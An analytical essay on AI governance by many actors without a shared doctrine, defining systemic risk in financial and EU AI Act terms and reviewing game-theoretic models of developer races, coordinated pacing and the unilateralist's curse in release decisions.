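# AI governance by many actors without a shared doctrine, and its effect on systemic risk

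## Shared doctrine, systemic risk and the actors involved

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text or code and answering scientific questions. No single body governs the most capable of these models. The companies that train them set their own limits on what is too dangerous to release, governments pass laws for their own territories, safety organisations test models and publish results, and some developers post their models online for anyone to download. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Most such measures are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

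People disagree about whether having so many separate sets of rules makes a large failure more likely. One worry is that developers with different rules will drift towards the loosest ones, because caution takes time and lets rivals get ahead. The opposite worry is that if all developers follow the same rule and it is mistaken, they will all make the same mistake at once. Examining either worry requires fixed definitions of "shared doctrine" and "systemic risk".

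### The four parts of a doctrine

A shared doctrine is a set of principles, accepted by all relevant actors, that specifies which risks count, what level of risk triggers action, what the action is and who decides. Suppose five developers agree that AI assistance with cyberattacks is a severe danger. They would have a shared doctrine if they also agreed to keep any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help from the public until safeguards work, and to let an outside evaluator judge whether a model has reached that level. The trigger would make clear which models they had committed to withhold, and the evaluator would keep developers from judging their own products under commercial pressure.

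A shared goal falls well short of a shared doctrine. Bengio and colleagues note that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. This list is the first part of a doctrine, but a government can accept all of it without having a view on which test result should stop a release.

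A technical standard is not enough to create a shared doctrine, because it settles only how to measure or document something. Two developers can run the same test, report it in the same format and disagree about the score at which to stop. For example, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, is a public-domain template policy for an imaginary developer, with sample wording and blank sections. If every company adopted it, their policies would look much alike but could still contain quite different thresholds.

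A shared law does not necessarily create a shared doctrine, even though it binds everyone it covers. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) for general-purpose AI (GPAI), describes one way to comply. A company that signs it must write down and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards required at each tier of risk, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed. All signatories must therefore have thresholds, but each company sets its own. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act thereby delegates key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private actors. The drafters allowed this latitude because they regarded the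 best safety methods as unsettled and wanted to recognise developers who reach equal or better results by other means.

Political scientists have a related concept, the international regime. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) gave a regime four components: principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures. These may be explicit or implicit, and actors' expectations converge around them in a given area of international relations. He defined principles as beliefs about facts, causes and what is right, norms as standards of behaviour that express rights and obligations, rules as specific instructions or prohibitions, and decision-making procedures as the prevailing practices for collective choice. The parts of a doctrine closely match these components. A view on which risks count is a principle, a trigger and its required action are rules, and who decides is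 a matter of procedure.

A doctrine requires more agreement than a regime because actors must also agree on the rules. A regime may be implicit, and Krasner held that many different rules can be consistent with the same principles and norms, so a regime survives when only its rules change. By these definitions, AI may already have a thin regime without a doctrine, since people in the field expect a leading developer to publish a safety framework.

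Krasner's examples also show that similar behaviour does not prove agreement. In the trade negotiations of the 1970s, rich and poor countries accepted the same special treatment for developing economies. The rich countries regarded it as a temporary exception to equal treatment, while the poor countries' representatives regarded it as a new norm of redistribution. Krasner also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the restraints observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing the enemy's sanctuaries, were not a regime because they rested on short-term interest and lapsed when interests changed. The same may hold for AI. Two companies that halt work at the same capability level share a doctrine only if both accept the reason for halting. If one halted only because its rival did, it will resume when the rival does.

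### Two meanings of systemic risk

The older meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. *Systemic risk* (BIS, 2010) defines it as a risk of disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) developed this definition with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board. The IMF considers negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on third parties, fundamental to the definition. BIS gives a bank losing money on a risky investment as an example of a loss that is not systemic.

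Failure can become systemic through links between institutions, as when one bank's collapse leaves sound banks without the payments it owed them. It can also come from common exposure, as when a nationwide fall in house prices hurts every mortgage lender, even those that have no dealings with one another. Trichet (2009), in *Systemic Risk*, a lecture he gave as president of the European Central Bank, added a slower process in which imbalances build up during good years and then unwind abruptly. BIS points out that this kind of risk can be highest when it looks lowest, because calm conditions encourage people to drop their margins of safety. Montagna, Torri and Covi (2020), in *On the origin of systemic risk*, defined systemic risk as the probability that a large number of banks go into distress simultaneously.

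Both channels have plausible counterparts in AI. A failure spreads when criminals use one company's stolen model against other companies. Several developers have a common exposure if they clear their models with the same flawed test, which could lead to what engineers would call a common-cause failure. The distinction matters for doctrine because shared rules could weaken one channel or strengthen the other. Sharing incident reports quickly might stop a failure from spreading, while relying on one approved test might cause several failures at once.

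The legal meaning comes from the EU AI Act, whose definitions stand in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Article 3(65) has several conditions:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
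- It must be capable of propagating at scale across the value chain, the sequence of firms that build on a model and sell the result.

The definition compares a model with the most advanced models of its time, so an ability that qualifies one year can fall short a few years later. The Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold.

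Carey argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk has moved a long way from the financial one, which concerns failures inside an interconnected system. The Act also covers harm that arises from a model's interaction with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes. Carey regards the category as largely a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do. Bengio and colleagues use the term in another way, which can mislead readers. They sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy in the last group. A cyberattack that crippled a country's hospitals would count as malicious use in their scheme, however far it spread.

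The financial and legal senses of systemic risk differ when a single developer has a serious accident. Suppose one of the world's most capable models, at work for a regional ambulance service, corrupts the dispatch software, and patients die before staff restore the system. The developer corrects the fault within a day, no other service suffers, and no other company's model fails. This accident is grave, but like the bank's bad investment, it is not a systemic event in the financial sense. Article 3(65) does not require a second failure, so the risk behind the accident may well be systemic in the legal sense if the fault came from an ability that only the most advanced models have and the developer sells the same model to thousands of other customers. In that case, the harm was foreseeable, affected public safety and could have propagated down the value chain.

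The reverse can also happen. Suppose a dozen firms with modest models depend on the same defective software library and all break down on the same morning, stopping work at hospitals and banks. That failure is systemic in the financial sense, but it probably falls outside Article 3(65) because the danger is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

The financial sense of "systemic risk" better suits a question about many actors with separate rules. Without a qualifier, the term therefore means the risk of harm that spreads beyond the actor who caused it and impairs a whole sector or society. This definition excludes the ambulance accident, but such an accident still matters because it could set off wider harm.

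### Who can decide what

Frontier developers train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. The EU chapter's drafters gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples in 2025. Each developer can decide alone when to start or stop training, where to set its thresholds, whether to release a model and to whom. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also switch the model off. It cannot control what its competitors do while it delays training or release.

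Safety organisations and evaluators hold much less formal power. They choose what to test, what to recommend and, as far as their agreements with developers allow, what to publish, but they cannot stop a release. Their influence depends on access and on independence, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free of its control. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a government, but the EU drafters observed that it has no regulation to enforce, so its position is closer to an evaluator's than to a regulator's.

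Only governments can compel other actors to comply. The European Commission, for instance, can on its own initiative designate a model as carrying systemic risk, which places extra duties on the provider. But a government can set minimum requirements only for its own market and must persuade others to do the same. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a handful of countries develop advanced AI systems, while borders do little to limit access to many of them.

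Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can run and alter them. Some of these developers are also frontier developers. An open-weight release differs from other releases in that nobody can reverse it. In the definitions the European Commission reproduces, a recall means returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. No one can do any of these for copies on thousands of private machines. One open-weight developer acting alone can therefore bind everyone else with a single decision.

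### Many centres of decision

Polycentric governance is governance by several partly independent centres of decision that can check and learn from one another. The four groups potentially form such an arrangement, but evidence is needed to show whether they actually check and learn from one another. A regime complex is a narrower idea from the study of international relations. Carnegie Endowment describes it as a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements with different actors, functions and principles, in which no institution has authority over the rest. It considers this form suited to AI because different tasks need different bodies, membership can vary with the issue, and work can begin without a treaty. It concedes that the parts may be incoherent, with gaps and duplication, and that dissatisfied countries may go forum shopping, which means turning to whichever body suits them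 or founding a new one. To remedy incoherence, it proposes that countries negotiate shared principles and norms from the outset. Many centres of decision can therefore share a doctrine, and evidence in favour of having several institutions is not by itself evidence against common rules.

### The question in testable form

Separate rule-setting should be compared with a common floor, a minimum requirement that binds every actor but leaves each free to be stricter. Comparing it with no rules at all, or with a single world regulator, would make the answer too easy. Relative to a common floor, separate rule-setting could change the chance of one failure, the chance of many failures together, or the speed of response.

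The chance of one failure and the chance of many need separate treatment, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If n developers each have a probability p of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n and the chance that all fail is p^n. With five developers and p at 10 per cent, at least one fails in about 41 per cent of years, and all five fail in one year in 100,000. If all five instead rely on the same method and fail only when it fails, the chance of at least one failure drops to 10 per cent and the chance that all five fail rises to 10 per cent. The average number of failures per year is one half in both cases.

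Supporters of a common floor argue that it would lower p, each developer's probability of failure, especially for the most careless developer. If it lowered p to 5 per cent and left the failures independent, the chance of at least one failure would fall to about 23 per cent, and a joint failure would become even rarer. Supporters of variety argue that a floor in practice leads to a shared method, since companies tend to satisfy a requirement in whatever way the regulator has already accepted. The disagreement is about how much a floor reduces each developer's risk and how much it makes their failures likely to coincide, which are both empirical questions.

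Speed of response is the time between the first sign of trouble and protective action by others who are exposed to it. Trichet called speed one of the greatest challenges for policy makers in a crisis, and recalled that the turmoil of September 2008 spread around the world in half-days. An agreed trigger could save time by removing the need to argue about whether to act. It could also delay action if actors wait for a joint decision that each could have taken alone. Reporting rules help only partly. A signatory of the EU code must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach to public authorities within five days of learning that its model was involved. Whether a rival with a similar model hears of the breach in time depends on what those authorities do next.

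Doctrine might also change none of the three. Krasner discusses the scholar Susan Strange's view that regimes are easily upset when bargaining power or perceived interests shift, and so explain little. Most contributors to the volume he introduced took a middle position. They thought regimes can matter when actors who each pursue their own interest end up with a result that is worse for all of them, but not when each actor cares only about being ahead of the others. AI developers are partly in both situations, since all of them would suffer from a catastrophe and each wants to be first.

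## Formal models of competing developers

Game theorists have built mathematical models of how competing developers trade caution for speed. These models leave out almost everything about real companies, but they let a researcher change one feature of a race at a time and work out whether competitors become more or less careful. In most of these models, researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its choice while the others kept theirs.

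### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

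A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when its maximum, μ, is large, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, while skill can change the score by much more.

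Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), and it rises with the number of teams because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own carelessness. With μ and e both at 1, the probability is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

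Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, development is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, so a leader with a small lead takes more risk. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, if skill matters little and enmity is low, but it can be less safe under other conditions.

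In the model, adding teams lowers the risk of disaster only when teams know just their own capability and skill counts for far more than risk-taking. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

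Enmity is the easiest of these quantities to change by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If a firm doesn't count the donated money as a loss, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity, and a leader with a given lead doubles its safety level, up to the maximum. The pledge can work without agreement on what a safe model is, but the firms have to believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

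### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team that joins the race brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. The firms are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each splits its resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

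They also found a critical number of firms above which every firm keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger below the critical number, because firms put some of the extra into safety, but increases the danger above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with few competitors.

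Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, pushed the same logic further. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. If S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower, the payoffs are:

- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between them. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D. But deployment is worth its risks only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). If I is 1, π is one half and S is zero, a player rushes to deploy once the prize V exceeds 2, but deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds 12 when D is 10, or 102 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the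 "suicide region", which widens as D increases.

This result depends heavily on what the players compare. Tan considers the moment when a developer is about to deploy and leaves the value of waiting to later research, so the players never weigh a future in which both hold back while safety improves. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied the choice before the race begins and found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, because the prospect of a large enough disaster can deter developers who can still stop together, but not one that is sure its rival will go ahead.

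Tan also considers the case where each developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Leading then becomes more attractive by D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium grows with D, so the developer most afraid of a catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry. The two developers cannot each be safer than the other, so an evaluator whom both trusted could remove the premium for at least one of them. Without a shared doctrine, separate safety tests with separate definitions let both go on believing they are the safer one.

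### Restraint without an enforcer

The players in these models each act once. Real developers watch one another and can change course, which might let them slow down together without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk rises or stays the same as the firm moves further ahead of the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

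The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger the firms would face if they raced from the threshold. When two equal firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, both prefer to race, and permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is impossible. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up all of its own profit growth, (1 − g)α, which is a larger amount. If the hazard is above that amount, a firm does better by slowing down even against a rival that never stops, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.

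When the effective hazard lies between two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2, β to 1 and g to 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and they set the effective hazard to 0.9. A firm with a small lead that expects its rival to match its restraint keeps to the threshold, and both firms are better off. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it races too, because slowing down for a while would earn it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. The two cases differ only in the firm's expectations, which a shared doctrine could shape without any power to punish. The firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat that if either departs from the agreed path, both will race for good.

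Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, assumes most of a doctrine from the start. Both firms see the same safety threshold, know when someone has crossed it and understand what will follow. The model works without an enforcer because the firms never disagree about where the threshold is. Pacing also does not begin from every position. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for it to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the leader exposed to disaster in the meantime.

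Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain when the hazard is intermediate. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months' development at full speed, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts to race. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, provided that the risk also has a low enough ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

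Openness about capabilities thus worsens outcomes in Armstrong and colleagues' model and improves them in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, so a leader can learn only how close the second team is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. The assumption that firms can respond fits an industry that releases models repeatedly, but it fits less well near the end of a race, when a response might come too late.

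### The hazard externality and the contest for the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to calculate how much faster competing developers move than they would under a common rule. In the model, each developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger AI. The race covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability research speeds up as AI improves, because the AI helps with it.

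Gan models the risk of losing control over AI. This risk comes from using a model of a given capability, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay therefore lowers risk by giving safety knowledge time to build up, but also adds risk by prolonging exposure to the model already in use. Gan calls the net reduction in accumulated hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month".

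Two forces make a developer refuse delays that the industry as a whole would accept. The first is the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores. With three equal developers, one that speeds up endangers the future profits of all three but considers only the risk to its own third. The second force is the contest for commercial leadership. In the baseline, arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating it by 2.5. Some developer wins the contest however fast the industry moves, so what one developer gains by arriving earlier, its rivals lose, and the group as a whole gains nothing.

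Gan expresses the forces as a hurdle, which is the value a month of delay must have before anyone accepts it. Under a common rule, the hurdle is the discount rate r, which reflects the greater value of earlier profits and is set here at 0.25 per cent a month. For N racing developers, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π, in this model, is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, the externality adds 0.5 percentage points to the discount rate and the contest adds 7.5. The total is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

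| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing (baseline) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed no longer affects the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
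| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this calculation is much more drastic than a common floor. It sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximises their joint profits, and that level is close to zero. Takeoff still finishes because installed compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot of research. The last row is a better guide to a rule that governments might adopt, and the probability of catastrophe there is still almost one half.

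In Gan's model, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', more developers mean more risk, although Gan lets each new developer bring its own compute. Gan's baseline also divides a fixed total danger among the developers. When Gan instead gave each developer a fixed amount of danger, research shares could fall as developers joined, but total risk still rose in every case from one to five developers.

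### One developer's restraint and the White House Accord

If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. UChicago Harris reports that in their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

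In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is small. With three developers, the response changes direction at a ratio of three to one, which is exactly the baseline ratio. Even the direction of the rivals' first reaction therefore depends on a ratio that Gan assumed.

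A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, according to Gan, because each would gain by breaking it. The apparent conflict with Fudenberg and Koh arises because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot respond if a rival cheats. Gan has therefore shown only that a pledge fails when nobody can retaliate, not that pledges on speed always fail.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit the speed of development and each company still gains as much from speed as before. More safety research could still reduce the danger. If every developer raised it from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the probability of catastrophe among racing developers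 would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The fall would be larger if developers did not respond to safer conditions by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would bring the probability down to 4.1 per cent.

The 53.6 per cent figure deserves more attention than Gan gives it. In this calculation, a minimum safety share for all developers achieves more than a near-halt by one developer, and not much less than a common rule with a 12-month limit on delay. But the accord requires no such share, and Gan did not model whether the accord's audits would work.

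### Why full publication would slow the race

Gan found that developers also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings as soon as they make them. All of them then work from the same frontier, so no one can get ahead and the contest ends. Publication also removes the externality. A developer that does more research brings forward everyone's arrival and raises the danger they all share, in equal proportion. It can no longer bring forward only its own arrival while leaving most of the added danger to the others. Ending the contest alone leaves research at 0.33 per cent of compute, while full publication reduces it to 0.06 per cent.

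Actual releases do not meet the assumptions behind this result. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a head start until then, which restores part of the contest. Research that it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. An open-weight release is even further from those assumptions, because it gives others a finished AI model and may reveal little of the research now under way. The only danger in Gan's model is a loss of control, so it omits the harm that people might do with a downloaded AI model. Gan has shown that secrecy is part of what makes racing worthwhile, but this gives little guidance on whether to post a particular AI model online.

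### Mechanisms and magnitudes

Gan assumed the 18 months in the comparison between 18 and 69 months, so the comparison is not a forecast. That duration and the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as judgements used for illustration. Gan then set κ, the sensitivity of the contest, to the value that makes three developers choose the assumed 50 per cent research share. The model is therefore not evidence that competition produces a race of that speed. It shows how sensitive the contest would have to be if developers did race that fast, and what would follow if a rule removed their reason to race.

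The fit fails when takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50 per cent research an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so hurrying through the dangerous stages reduces exposure more. Developers still raced when Gan kept κ at its baseline value and shortened takeoff to 9 or 12 months, raising research to the maximum of 95 per cent.

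Lowering the assumed danger changes the results more. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hazard externality also replaces the contest as the larger cause of the gap between racing and the common rule. In the baseline, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of that gap if it is removed first and 39 per cent if it is removed after the externality, an average of 65 per cent. In the 25 per cent case, the average is 44 per cent. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 per cent, the fit fails again, because discounting and the externality alone would push developers past 50 per cent research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5 to 10 per cent, but these are not directly comparable because they did not assume a full-speed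 takeoff.

The direction of the effect is more robust than its size. A common rule on speed does better than racing in every variation that Gan reports, and Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues, using different assumptions, also find that competition for a large first prize usually reduces caution. These results agree partly because all of the models reward arriving first and make safety slow or expensive. Estimating the size of the effect would require measuring how much a month's lead is worth and how quickly safety research reduces danger.

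These models hardly address the case for variety, because they assume that whoever sets the common rule already knows the hazard and chooses correctly. But Gan's equations do show how a mistaken rule could do harm. If safety research produced no knowledge, each month of delay would only add a month of exposure, and a rule that slowed every developer would make all of them more dangerous at once.

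## Formal models of many separate decisions

A developer might release a dangerous AI model even without competitive pressure. Developers who care only about the common good can still disagree about whether a model is safe, and the most optimistic may release it while the others hold back. In formal models of such disagreement, the outcome depends on whose judgement determines the release and on whether the developers tend to make the same mistakes.

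### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet by releasing the particles.

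In one model, an action has an unknown true value V. Each of N agents estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative and F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, each agent has a probability p = 1 − F(−V) of wrongly acting. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so about 58 per cent of the time.

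The group is biased towards action even though each agent's errors are symmetric, because the agent with the highest estimate determines the outcome, and that estimate tends to be too high. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and overpays. Tan also applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to a developer that rushes to pre-empt a less careful rival, but that result depends on race incentives, which Bostrom and colleagues leave out.

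Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it. One is for agents to share their information and reasoning, although this is sometimes slow or dangerous and may not end the disagreement. Another is for each agent to correct its own estimate by working out what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, four agents should act only if they estimate a value of at least 1. By the formula above, this rule cuts the chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 from about 50 to 9 per cent, and at least one would still take an action worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations.

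Agents can also keep their own opinions but defer to existing law or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could discuss its safety. Even a rule that only the tallest member may decide would remove the group's bias, because only one person's judgement would count. National law can fail when an action has effects abroad, because the countries then become the agents and the most optimistic one permits what the others forbid. A shared minimum standard that covers only some countries would not solve this problem.

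The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the result requires agents who naively act on their own impressions. A rational agent knows that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction suggests the action is harmful. But if everyone held back for this reason, inaction would reveal nothing, so in equilibrium agents with a favourable impression act only some of the time. With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each acts on a favourable impression about 15 per cent of the time. The post's formulas then give a 43 per cent chance that someone takes a harmful action, compared with 99 per cent for naive agents, and an 18 per cent chance that nobody takes a beneficial one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so isolated developers who reason carefully would still do much worse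 than if they decided jointly.

### When everyone's consent is required

Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite error, in which one mistaken developer blocks a beneficial release. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as formally equivalent, with the sign reversed, and cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Suppose a release is beneficial and needs the agreement of five developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If their errors are independent, there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one will block it.

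In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that somebody be able to stop a dangerous step, as when a single "no-go" holds a rocket launch. Whether one objection should be enough to block a release depends on how the harm from a bad release compares with the benefit lost by blocking a good one. Suppose that half of all proposed releases are harmful and that each of five developers independently misjudges either kind 10 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to approve lets through one in 100,000 harmful releases but blocks 41 per cent of beneficial ones. A majority vote gets about 0.9 per cent of each kind wrong. Unanimity is therefore better only if a harmful release does more than about 47 times as much harm as a beneficial one does good. A model that could help to start a pandemic might meet this condition, but most faulty software would not.

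Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that their principle of conformity would seem to have required Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped to offset this.

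Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that institutions often already manage the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thought the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. His drug example suggests judging an AI release by whether anyone can still catch a mistake afterwards, a test that open-weight releases fail.

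### Five developers and one harmful release

The earlier example of five developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, also applies to release decisions. Suppose each developer has built a model with the same dangerous ability, and a failure means wrongly judging that model safe to release. If all five rely on a single shared judgement instead of independent ones, the chance of at least one wrong release falls from 41 to 10 per cent, but the chance of five wrong releases rises from 0.001 to 10 per cent. The expected number of wrong releases stays at 0.5 because sharing a judgement only groups the mistakes into fewer, larger events.

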